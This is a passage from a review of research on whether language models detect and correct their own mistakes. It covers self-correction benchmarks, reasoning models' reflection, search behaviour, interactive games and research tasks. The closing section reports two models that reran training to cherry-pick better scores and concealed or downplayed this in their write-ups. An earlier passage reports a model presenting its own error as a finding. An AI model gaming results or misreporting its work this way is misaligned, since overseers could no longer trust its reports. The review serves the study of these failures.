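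Naik and colleagues describe two ways judges miss a flaw. Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty reasoning and accepts it. In other cases it notices a missing step, fills it in, and gives the proof credit for it. To counter the second problem, they use one prompt that instructs the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

How well a model checks an answer depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Naik and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to grade strictly step by step, its balanced accuracy dropped by as much as 27 points because it rejected so many correct proofs. They also searched for prompts that would draw out a smaller model's ability to find errors. With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of 140 known errors at least once, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. But some of the prompts also led it to reject up to 37% of correct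 proofs, showing that it often couldn't tell a serious objection from a baseless one.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models agree with pass/fail grades as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost, so paying for the strongest judge may not be necessary. Requiring a unanimous vote makes an acceptance more trustworthy but rejects more good proofs than a majority vote does.

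Assigning partial credit is harder than giving a pass/fail verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO to make 48 solutions worth between 0 and 7 points. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

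Even with both aids, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many per solution, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few, so model graders no longer all score too high. The sample is small and covers only six problems, but the result without aids is worrying for self-review because a model checking its own answer has no correct solution to compare it with.

### Do models go easier on their own work?

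Ordinary language models often fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. Tsui (2025) showed this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing identical errors in both positions. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but when Tsui inserted the 3 as the beginning of the model's own reply, the model stopped there without correcting it.

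Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's output / accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own output instead of a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages but only 21% of the same errors in its own output has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that let researchers insert text into a reply, had a blind spot of 41%.

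Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, close to the 89% it reached with reasoning on. The model could evidently correct most of these errors and only needed a cue to start.

Tsui traces the problem to training examples. The median number of words such as "wait" or "hold on" is zero in the examples typically used for ordinary chat models, but 30 and 170 in two collections of text from reasoning models. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

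Where the text appears in the conversation also has a separate effect. In two small models, Tsui measured how internal activity differed between errors in the model's output and errors in a user's message. Subtracting this difference from the activity while the model processed its own error made the model more likely to correct it. "Wait" barely changed this part of the activity, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

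Tsui planted the errors, and many were simple ones that the models wouldn't have made themselves, so the blind spot doesn't measure the share of errors that models overlook in normal use. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made into a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. All the test solutions were also wrong, so the results don't show how many right answers models would change to wrong ones after "Wait". The word is a hint that something is wrong, much like the prompts that led GPT-3.5 to abandon "field".

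Some evidence suggests that models are slightly worse at checking their own answers when they can see them. Samanta and colleagues had models write questions about the facts and calculations in their solutions, then answer those questions without seeing the solutions. This raised the share of wrong answers the models caught by four percentage points, with no increase in false alarms.

Models also show signs of favouritism when they grade proofs. On the 2025 USAMO, OpenAI's o4-mini overrated OpenAI's models more than it overrated others. To avoid the risk of such bias, Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their tests because it had written their synthetic solutions. But a grader could also overrate related models because they write in a familiar style or make the same mistakes it does. Separating these explanations would require giving a grader its own proofs and equally good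 proofs by other models, without revealing which model wrote each one. The 2026 grading studies weren't designed to do this.

Even a perfectly impartial model would probably miss more errors in its own work than in other people's because, like a person, it would still have any misunderstanding of the problem when it checked its answer. That would explain why presenting a model's real errors as someone else's helped it catch only a few more of them.

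## Do reasoning models correct themselves while they are working?

Reasoning models correct some of their errors as they work, but far less often than their frequent use of "wait" suggests. In eight open models from 2025, checking after a first answer fixed between 7% and 19% of wrong answers, minus the right answers it made wrong. When researchers plant an error in the chain of thought, similar models usually recover, probably because a planted error is easier to notice than one the model made itself.

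### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. Partway through its training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned through reinforcement learning alone, had to find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1

The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root and squared again to get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

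DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink without being taught. They also counted how often the model used ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common after step 8,000.

But the passage DeepSeek printed doesn't show a correction. The equation the model had reached is right, and it factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, which gives the answer. After the "aha", the model repeats its earlier step of squaring both sides, and the passage ends. DeepSeek left out some of the text before the "wait", so the model may have made a mistake there, but a reader can't tell.

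The word counts are weak evidence too. The chains of thought grew much longer during the same training, so part of the rise may be due to the extra text. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses. At step 8,200, close to the point where the use of "wait" rose sharply, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from. They gave it 500 competition maths questions. Even before the reinforcement learning, it wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The training made this behaviour more frequent.

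They then tested whether reflection helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They took questions on which the model sometimes reflected, collected 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation for the growing length. The usual form of the training algorithm divides the penalty for a wrong attempt by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, that comes to −0.00058 per token over 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 over 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones, so wrong attempts can grow longer without getting better. Longer chains don't by themselves show that a model has learned to check its work.

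### Checking as a habit that training can strengthen

The reflection already present in base models may still matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

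Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, received identical training. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Qwen checked its results and backtracked more often than Llama from the start.

The researchers then showed Llama examples of checking and backtracking before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they included checking and backtracking. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at around 30% to 35%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra length.

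This is good evidence that the habits affect how much a model gains from training, at least in Countdown. The game suits these habits unusually well because a player can test any attempt with a little arithmetic and nearly always needs several.

Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) similarly mentions a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself without ever writing "wait, wait". Counting such phrases can therefore miss real corrections, as well as include phrases that correct nothing.

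### What happens after the first answer

A better method is to read the chains that models produce naturally and see whether reflection changed the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark every place in a chain where an answer appeared. They counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. In the egg problem from earlier, a reflection is corrective if the model writes 9, checks, and then writes 6, and confirmatory if it writes 6, checks, and writes 6 again.

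Researchers collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the reflections repeated the model's earlier answer, whether right or wrong, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives averages over the five sets for five of the models. The fourth column is the net gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

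| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Wrong first answers fixed, net (%) | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14 | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17 | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15 | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8 | 5,061 | 894 |

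The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because when about 80% of first answers are right, most reflections follow an answer that needs no correction. The models corrected a somewhat higher share of the answers that were wrong, but still left most of them uncorrected.

The eight models were much better at correcting themselves on easy problems. On MATH-500, the easiest set, they fixed between 29% and 67% of their wrong first answers, after subtracting the right answers they changed to wrong ones. On the 2025 AIME they fixed between 2% and 10%. This is probably because wrong answers to easy problems are often slips, while wrong answers to hard problems more often come from a faulty idea. However, some of the apparent corrections may be marking errors. When people checked the marked answers, about 6% had been marked incorrectly, and an intermediate result mistaken for a first answer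 will look like an error that the model later fixed. This matters most on MATH-500, where few first answers were wrong. The models also restated their answers more often on the easier problems, even though they had less need to.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that training mainly improved the first answer. The larger model's first answers improved by 4.6 points, while its gain from later reflection grew by only 0.3 points. For the smaller model, the figures were 7.7 and 0.1. But a model can write thousands of tokens before giving its first answer, and it may correct itself along the way, for example by writing 74, rechecking it and changing it to 84. Their method misses these corrections, which may be the most valuable ones.

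d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at the whole chain, but for something narrower: a point where the model drops one strategy for another. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. GPT-4o then judged more than a million chains from different stages of training. Only about 6.3% contained such a shift, and those chains were usually less accurate than the rest.

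The shifts didn't necessarily do harm, since a model may change strategy mostly when it is already failing. The models were also weak. Training raised the smallest one's maths score only from 31% to 35%, and that model solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles. These results are weak evidence about models that gained a lot from training.

Their most useful result comes from prompting the models to reconsider. They measured how uncertain a model was at each token by its entropy,

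H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. H is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When they told the models to reconsider answers written with high entropy, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. The models' own shifts didn't become reliably helpful when entropy was high. They could evidently do better on a second look, but didn't take one at the right times. Part of the gain may simply come from having another attempt.

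### Planting an error in the chain

The other method is to alter a chain of thought partway through and let the model continue. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted one error, such as a changed number or a multiplication in place of a division. The original model finished the solution as if it had written everything so far, and was not told that anything was wrong.

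One problem concerns an apartment building with 15 floors and 8 units on each floor. Three-quarters of the units are occupied, and the question is how many are empty. The planted error changed 8 to 6, so the solution began with 15 × 6 = 90 units. Llama 3.3 continued as follows:

1. It took three-quarters of 90 and got 67.5 occupied units.
2. It remarked that there can't be half a unit.
3. It went back to the question, found that each floor has 8 units, and corrected the total to 15 × 8 = 120.
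4. It recalculated the occupied units as 120 × 3/4 = 90, and the empty ones as 120 − 90 = 30, which is right.

In this example, a model without special reasoning training detected, located and corrected an error. It also depended on luck, because the planted number happened to produce a half unit, which revealed the error. If the number had been 4, the solution would have continued with 60 units, 45 occupied and 15 empty, without that clue. People doing statistics problems rely on the same kind of clue.

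These are the percentages of problems the models solved with and without a planted error in their own opening:

| Model | Word problems, no error | Word problems, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
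| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |

The first two are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost little on either test, while the three smallest models rarely recovered on the word problems. Llama and Qwen recovered often enough to suggest that reasoning training strengthens an ability that large models already have without it. DeepSeek-R1 is also by far the largest model here, so its size may explain part of its lead.

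von Recum and colleagues ran a much larger version in 2026 with nine open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve, and interrupted each chain at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. The seven kinds of interruption included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a harmless correct step written by another model. Each model then continued its own chain eight times, and counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

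In most cases, the models recovered on nearly all problems. The main exception was the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. In one set of tests, where the researchers interrupted the models 30% of the way through, this model recovered on 65% of problems, compared with 94% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 99% for QwQ-32B. The strongest models still recovered on more than 99% of problems when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

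Some of the "wrong" steps may not have been wrong, though. One maths problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. Von Recum and colleagues' example of a wrong step for this problem is 500 + N = 9N − 12, which correctly restates the condition and leads to the answer, 64. If many of the inserted steps were like this, the recovery rates for wrong steps are too high. The made-up fact for the same problem really is false, and the model rejected it at once with "Wait, no, that's not quite right".

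Recovering also made the chains longer. This table shows the average increase for five models, in per cent, leaving out the inserted text itself:

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Made-up fact | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14 | 32 | 66 | 665 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 9 | 15 | 124 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1 | 10 | 15 | 54 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 16 | 18 | 167 |
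| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 404 | 390 | 392 | 625 |

For most models, a mathematical error led to much less extra reasoning than an irrelevant paragraph did. Phi-4's chains of reasoning became about five times as long even after a correct step, so in its case the interruption itself seems to have caused the extra reasoning.

Sentences expressing doubt, such as "let me check", made up about 15% of ordinary reasoning. They became more common right after an interruption and returned to the usual level within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, keeping its content but removing most of the doubt, the original model continued in the more confident style. Only about 8% of its sentences then expressed doubt, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other kind of interruption.

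Silver and colleagues saw something similar in QwQ. Its score on the word problems fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model, instead of QwQ itself, had written the opening with the planted error. Checking in some models therefore seems to depend partly on the style of the text they are continuing. Phrases like "wait" seem to affect whether these models check their work, even though they often lead to no correction.

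### Why planted errors are easier to catch

DeepSeek-R1 solved 90% of the MATH-500 problems despite a planted error, but a later version of DeepSeek-R1 fixed only about 3% of its wrong first answers on the 2025 AIME. These results can both be true because recovering from a planted error is different from correcting an answer the model got wrong itself.

In the apartment problem, the question says 8 units per floor, and Llama would almost certainly have written 8 on its own. The 6 came from outside the model, so to recover, the model only has to do the calculation it would have done anyway. But if the model's own misunderstanding caused an error, it will probably still have that misunderstanding when it checks the line.

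Suppose that redoing a step is like making a new attempt at it. If a model does a certain step correctly in 95% of attempts and someone plants an error there, redoing the step will usually fix the error. But if a misunderstanding leads the model to do another step wrongly in 80% of attempts, it will repeat an error there 80% of the time.

The choice of problems widens the gap. von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved, so each model had a working solution to return to. In natural chains, wrong answers are concentrated on problems that are hard for the model. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be artificially easy to fix, and suggest planting wrong continuations to which the model itself assigns high probability. That would be a much better test. The planted errors in Self-Correction Bench may also be artificially easy to fix.

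High recovery rates after planted errors therefore show that a model can fix an error when something in the problem contradicts it, but not how often it notices its own mistakes. Chains of thought without planted errors are better evidence of that, although counting changes from one answer to the next misses any mistakes the model fixes before its first answer. Both methods need access to the full chain of thought, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models and may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

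### When earlier errors stay in the context

An error that a model doesn't correct can also make later errors more likely, because a language model predicts text that fits what came before, including any mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They tested it with a long but simple task, in which the model looks up numbers in a list at each turn and adds them to a running total. The model is given the list and the instructions, so a failure can't come from missing knowledge or a bad plan.

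In one study, researchers altered the record of a model's earlier answers so that it contained more or fewer errors, then measured accuracy at a later turn. Ordinary models did worse when the record contained more errors, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. Reasoning models didn't show the effect, possibly because they work out each turn afresh instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. This fits the finding that strong reasoning models can recover from several wrong steps in one chain of reasoning.

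After an ordinary model makes one mistake, its accuracy on the remaining steps may fall, so errors can accumulate faster and faster. This makes long tasks harder than a constant error rate would suggest.

Sinha and colleagues also examined failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that the same effect, in which earlier errors mislead the model, was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). In some of these cases, the model misjudged its progress because it relied on its own earlier output. In others, it detected a failure but attributed it to the wrong cause, then based its next steps on that misdiagnosis. These percentages are rough because whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

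## Do models change course when an approach is failing?

Models change course, but often at the wrong time. In early 2025, open reasoning models sometimes dropped promising ideas and sometimes repeated bad ones until they ran out of tokens. By late 2026, the strongest models adapted quickly in unfamiliar games that respond to every move. In open-ended research, where a bad result is harder to interpret, models still pursued weak ideas, gave up on good ones and presented failures as successes.

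It is harder to know when to replace a strategy than when to repair a step. If a solver writes 14 × 6 = 74, one recalculation shows that the line is wrong. But a lack of progress only makes it less likely that an approach will work. Suppose an approach has a 60% chance of being sound, and a sound approach has a 30% chance of producing the answer in each 1,000 tokens of work. After n thousand tokens without an answer, the chance that it is sound is

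0.6 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.4)

The figure falls from 51% after 1,000 tokens to 34% after 3,000 and 20% after 5,000. No single point proves that the approach has failed, and the best time to switch depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Leaving a good idea too early

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the habit of dropping promising ideas "underthinking". They studied two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and had another model split each chain of thought wherever the strategy changed. On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers averaged 418% more switches and 225% more tokens than correct ones.

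This doesn't show that switching caused the errors, since a model with no good ideas will also try one thing after another. So the researchers tested whether the abandoned ideas could have worked. They gave two other models the problem, the correct answer and one line of reasoning, and asked them to rate their confidence that it could lead to the answer. A line of reasoning counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. By this measure, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct line of reasoning, often near the beginning.

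That figure is less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues checked the judges on 90 lines of reasoning and found them right about 82% of the time. If a response contained ten hopeless lines and the judges had an 18% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance that they would approve at least one would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. The judges' mistakes probably aren't independent, which would lower this number, but many responses could still get credit for a good idea they didn't contain.

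The underthinking score for a wrong response is

score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct line) / (all tokens in the response)

A response scores zero if none of its lines of reasoning could have led to the correct answer. In one example, QwQ tried 25 lines of reasoning on a problem about two equations that resemble ellipses. The first could have led to the answer, but the model left it after 411 of the response's 7,681 tokens, so the response scored 95%. On the 2024 AIME, the average score was 65% for QwQ and 37% for DeepSeek-R1. On the hardest MATH-500 questions, DeepSeek-R1 had a higher average score than QwQ (65% compared with 58%), although it answered more of them correctly.

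Wang and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence because it changes how much a model switches. A model's probability for each possible next token comes from a raw score. For the first 600 tokens of each new line of reasoning, the researchers subtracted 3 from the raw scores of words such as "alternatively". This divides the odds of such a word by e³, or about 20, so a word with a 50% chance of coming next would have about a 5% chance instead. These are the results, averaged over 32 responses to each problem:

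| Model and test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Switching words before | Switching words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH-500 questions | 83.1 | 83.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

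Accuracy rose in every row, but larger reductions in switching didn't consistently bring larger gains. DeepSeek-R1's use of switching words fell by more than half, yet its score rose by only one point, which could be chance on a 30-problem exam. QwQ gained most on the test where its switching fell least. Premature switching therefore probably explains some of these models' errors, but not most. DeepSeek-R1's score fell slightly, to 72.4%, when it was instructed to finish every idea.

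### Keeping track of a search

The opposite failure is persisting with an approach that isn't working, as people do when a familiar method keeps them from seeing a better one. On the 2025 USAMO problems, models often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem, but each attempt started afresh, with no record of the earlier failures. Persistence within a single chain of thought is stronger evidence of this failure, because the model has access to its earlier work.

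*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes an extreme case. QwQ-32B had to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, for example with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). It alternated between two failed combinations about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. On the same puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, but eventually found a solution.

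Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning models wander among possible solutions instead of searching them systematically. A smaller puzzle shows the difference. Which of the numbers 9, 5 and 3 add up to 12? There are three choices to make, each with two options, so the search forms a tree with eight possible endings:

```
take 9 (total 9)
├── take 5 (total 14): too high, stop here
└── skip 5 (total 9)
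    ├── take 3 (total 12): solution
    └── skip 3 (total 9): too low
skip 9 (total 0)
└── 5 + 3 is only 8: too low, stop here
```

A systematic solver takes 9 and then 5, sees that 14 is too high, and goes back to the most recent choice that still has an untried option. It keeps the 9, skips the 5, takes the 3 and gets 12. Lu and colleagues set three conditions for such a search. Every move must follow the rules, the search must reach a solution, and every position visited must help reach a solution or rule something out.

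Models broke these conditions in several ways, all possible in this puzzle. A solver might remove the 5 but continue from the old total of 14. It might go back too far and drop the 9 as well, or conclude that 9 can't be part of any solution because 9 + 5 failed. Or it might try 9 + 5 again. An ordinary search program avoids these mistakes by keeping a list of the options it has tried. A reasoning model has to recover that information from its chain of thought, which may contain thousands of tokens of other text.

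Lu and colleagues also explain why careless searching can go unnoticed in tests. Suppose a solver keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each choice. If a solution lies k choices deep, the solver reaches it with probability qᵏ. If there are m solutions and the routes to them are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᵐ

With q at 95% and ten solutions, the solver's chance of success is 99.99% for a search 10 choices deep, 91% for 30, 55% for 50 and 6% for 100. A test of short problems would make this solver look perfect. The best-known report of such a collapse comes from a 2025 experiment with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, although researchers dispute what caused the collapse.

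The three conditions suit puzzles with a manageable number of options. They suit mathematics less well, because nobody can list all the possible approaches to a proof, and a good mathematician deliberately skips most of them. The mathematician in Schoenfeld's study succeeded by dropping bad ideas early.

### Games that respond to every move

A model writing a proof may get no sign that its approach has failed. But in ARC-AGI-3 games, every move produces a visible result, so the player can test its guesses about the rules and the goal. Each test uses a move, and players score higher when they need fewer moves. For comparison, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

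Models improved quickly on these games. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The November scores below include a perfect score (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) and a score for Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
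|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize examined how GPT-6 Astra played and found that, in the standard harness, the model wrote notes in a compact notation of its own. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did, and which moves had to come next. Earlier models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were more precise. Precise notes make a wrong guess easier to catch, because a single move can disprove a rule that predicts exactly where an object will go.

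In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added rules for combat and later a model of how the patrols moved, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. So it kept the parts of its theory that worked and extended the rest. These results are for the model with its tools, which the human players didn't have.

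Even without those tools, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in its max-effort run with preserved reasoning, and it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. A player who held on to a false rule for long would waste moves, so Astra probably drops false rules quickly. This evidence is indirect, because ARC Prize counted moves and didn't count how often the model changed its mind.

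ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve. The result suggests that the weaker models mainly struggled to find the right theory of the game, rather than to carry out a plan.

Preserving the model's earlier reasoning also made play more efficient. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the harness that preserved reasoning used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. One likely reason is that notes tend to record what a player currently believes, while the full reasoning also includes the ideas it has ruled out. Without that record, a model may have to work out again why an idea failed.

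These games are small and always respond to a move in the same way, which makes it easy to learn from mistakes in them. But when the research group Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a longer, complex board game, it found little evidence that they improved with experience (*The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). Epoch AI says it chose an obscure game so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned about it in training. The test came before GPT-6 Astra.

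A model can also play a long game well without learning much during play. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, GPT-6 Astra was winning 98% of its runs of the card game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. But the game is nearly a decade old, and models already have a lot of information about it. On the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026, Astra won 35% of its runs, compared with an estimated 95% for top human players.

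### Software and research tasks

In long software tasks, reasoning models became less likely to repeat a failed action but still often stopped too soon. In 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, classified failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Giving up early or submitting unchecked work accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. Part of that increase may be because o1 could solve the easier tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

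These counts are small and the models are old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also from METR, noted that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as well.

Research tasks are a harder test of whether models change course, because a bad result may mean that the idea is wrong, the program testing it contains an error, or the experiment is too small to show an effect. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning studies. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

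*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra misread its own mistake in one task. Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Because it attributed the failure to the models rather than to the token limit, it had no reason to change the experiment.

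In November, Epoch AI published results for six newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the grading criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. They may have relied on their first attempts because they overrated them. The graders applied their own organisation's standards, so another employer might have accepted more of the work.

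Giving a model more time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2026, researchers from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) the central questions of unpublished research papers. According to R&D World, the agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

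Buntz writes that the agents could search the literature, write code and run experiments, but repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses. They also struggled to use reviewers' comments, so telling them about a problem was often not enough to get them to take a better approach. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". The reviewers may have been somewhat harsh because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges, they knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred the approach they had taken themselves.

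An agent can also drift from its plan without deciding to. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a team of six AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. One recurring problem was "implementation drift under execution pressure", where the work moved away from the intended method as the agents tried to carry it out. The resulting experiment may be a poor test of the original idea.

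Models can also abandon a good research idea too early. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks an agent to invent a method for improving a trained language model, then compares the gain with that from SDPO, a recent method. Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the model started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several experiments gave negative results. The SDPO paper had shown that the method worked, so the fault was probably in the implementation. This is like abandoning the all-small method in the egg problem because an arithmetic slip gave 8.5 boxes.

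### Reporting success after a failure

Two other models in the same evaluation noticed that they weren't making progress and hid it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to find its own method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Owen and Bye excluded gains from rerunning the training and accounted for how much the method slowed training.

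Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. This makes a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. If a method has no effect and scores from repeated runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. But since the models had recognised the problem, better error detection alone wouldn't have prevented the misleading reports.

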